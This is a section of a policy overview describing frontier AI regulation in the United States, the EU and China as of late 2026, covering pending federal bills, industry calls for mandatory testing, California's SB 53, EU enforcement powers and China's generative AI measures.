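### US, EU and Chinese rules in December 2026

The United States has no federal law that sets general safety requirements for frontier models. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in summer 2026, including one that would require audits and incident reporting from advanced AI developers, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senate negotiators were working on a stronger draft that month. It would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

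Large developers have asked for binding rules too. In September OpenAI called for mandatory, capability-based regulation, including evaluations that a model would have to pass before deployment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*. Microsoft went further in December, calling for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release and a debate about whether the law should ban the most dangerous capabilities. For now, the federal government relies on the voluntary framework and existing powers such as export controls.

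California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it does not require approval before they release a model. In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue that how California implements the law will affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. The Senate draft could end that influence by overriding state laws.

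The EU has the broadest binding rules of the three. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce systemic risks since August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers were due to start a year later. Those powers include ordering a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, so the EU can combine a general capability rule with an order against one product. But The Next Web reported in September that the EU had just agreed to "thin out" a design similar to the one OpenAI was requesting.

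Companies can prepare for the EU's and California's rules together to some extent. METR based its safety framework template mainly on the EU's Code of Practice and partly on other sources, including SB 53, but it warns that the template may not fully comply.

China regulates chatbots mainly as public services. Its 2023 interim measures on generative AI require providers whose services could influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures exempt research and services that are not available to the public in mainland China. They were designed to control the content services provide to people there, so they are poorly suited to preventing someone abroad from downloading a model and removing its refusals.

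Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese, so US rules on publishing weights will have limited effect unless China adopts similar ones. *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that AI was a subject of Xi Jinping's visit to the White House in September, and describes the start of a dialogue between the two countries.
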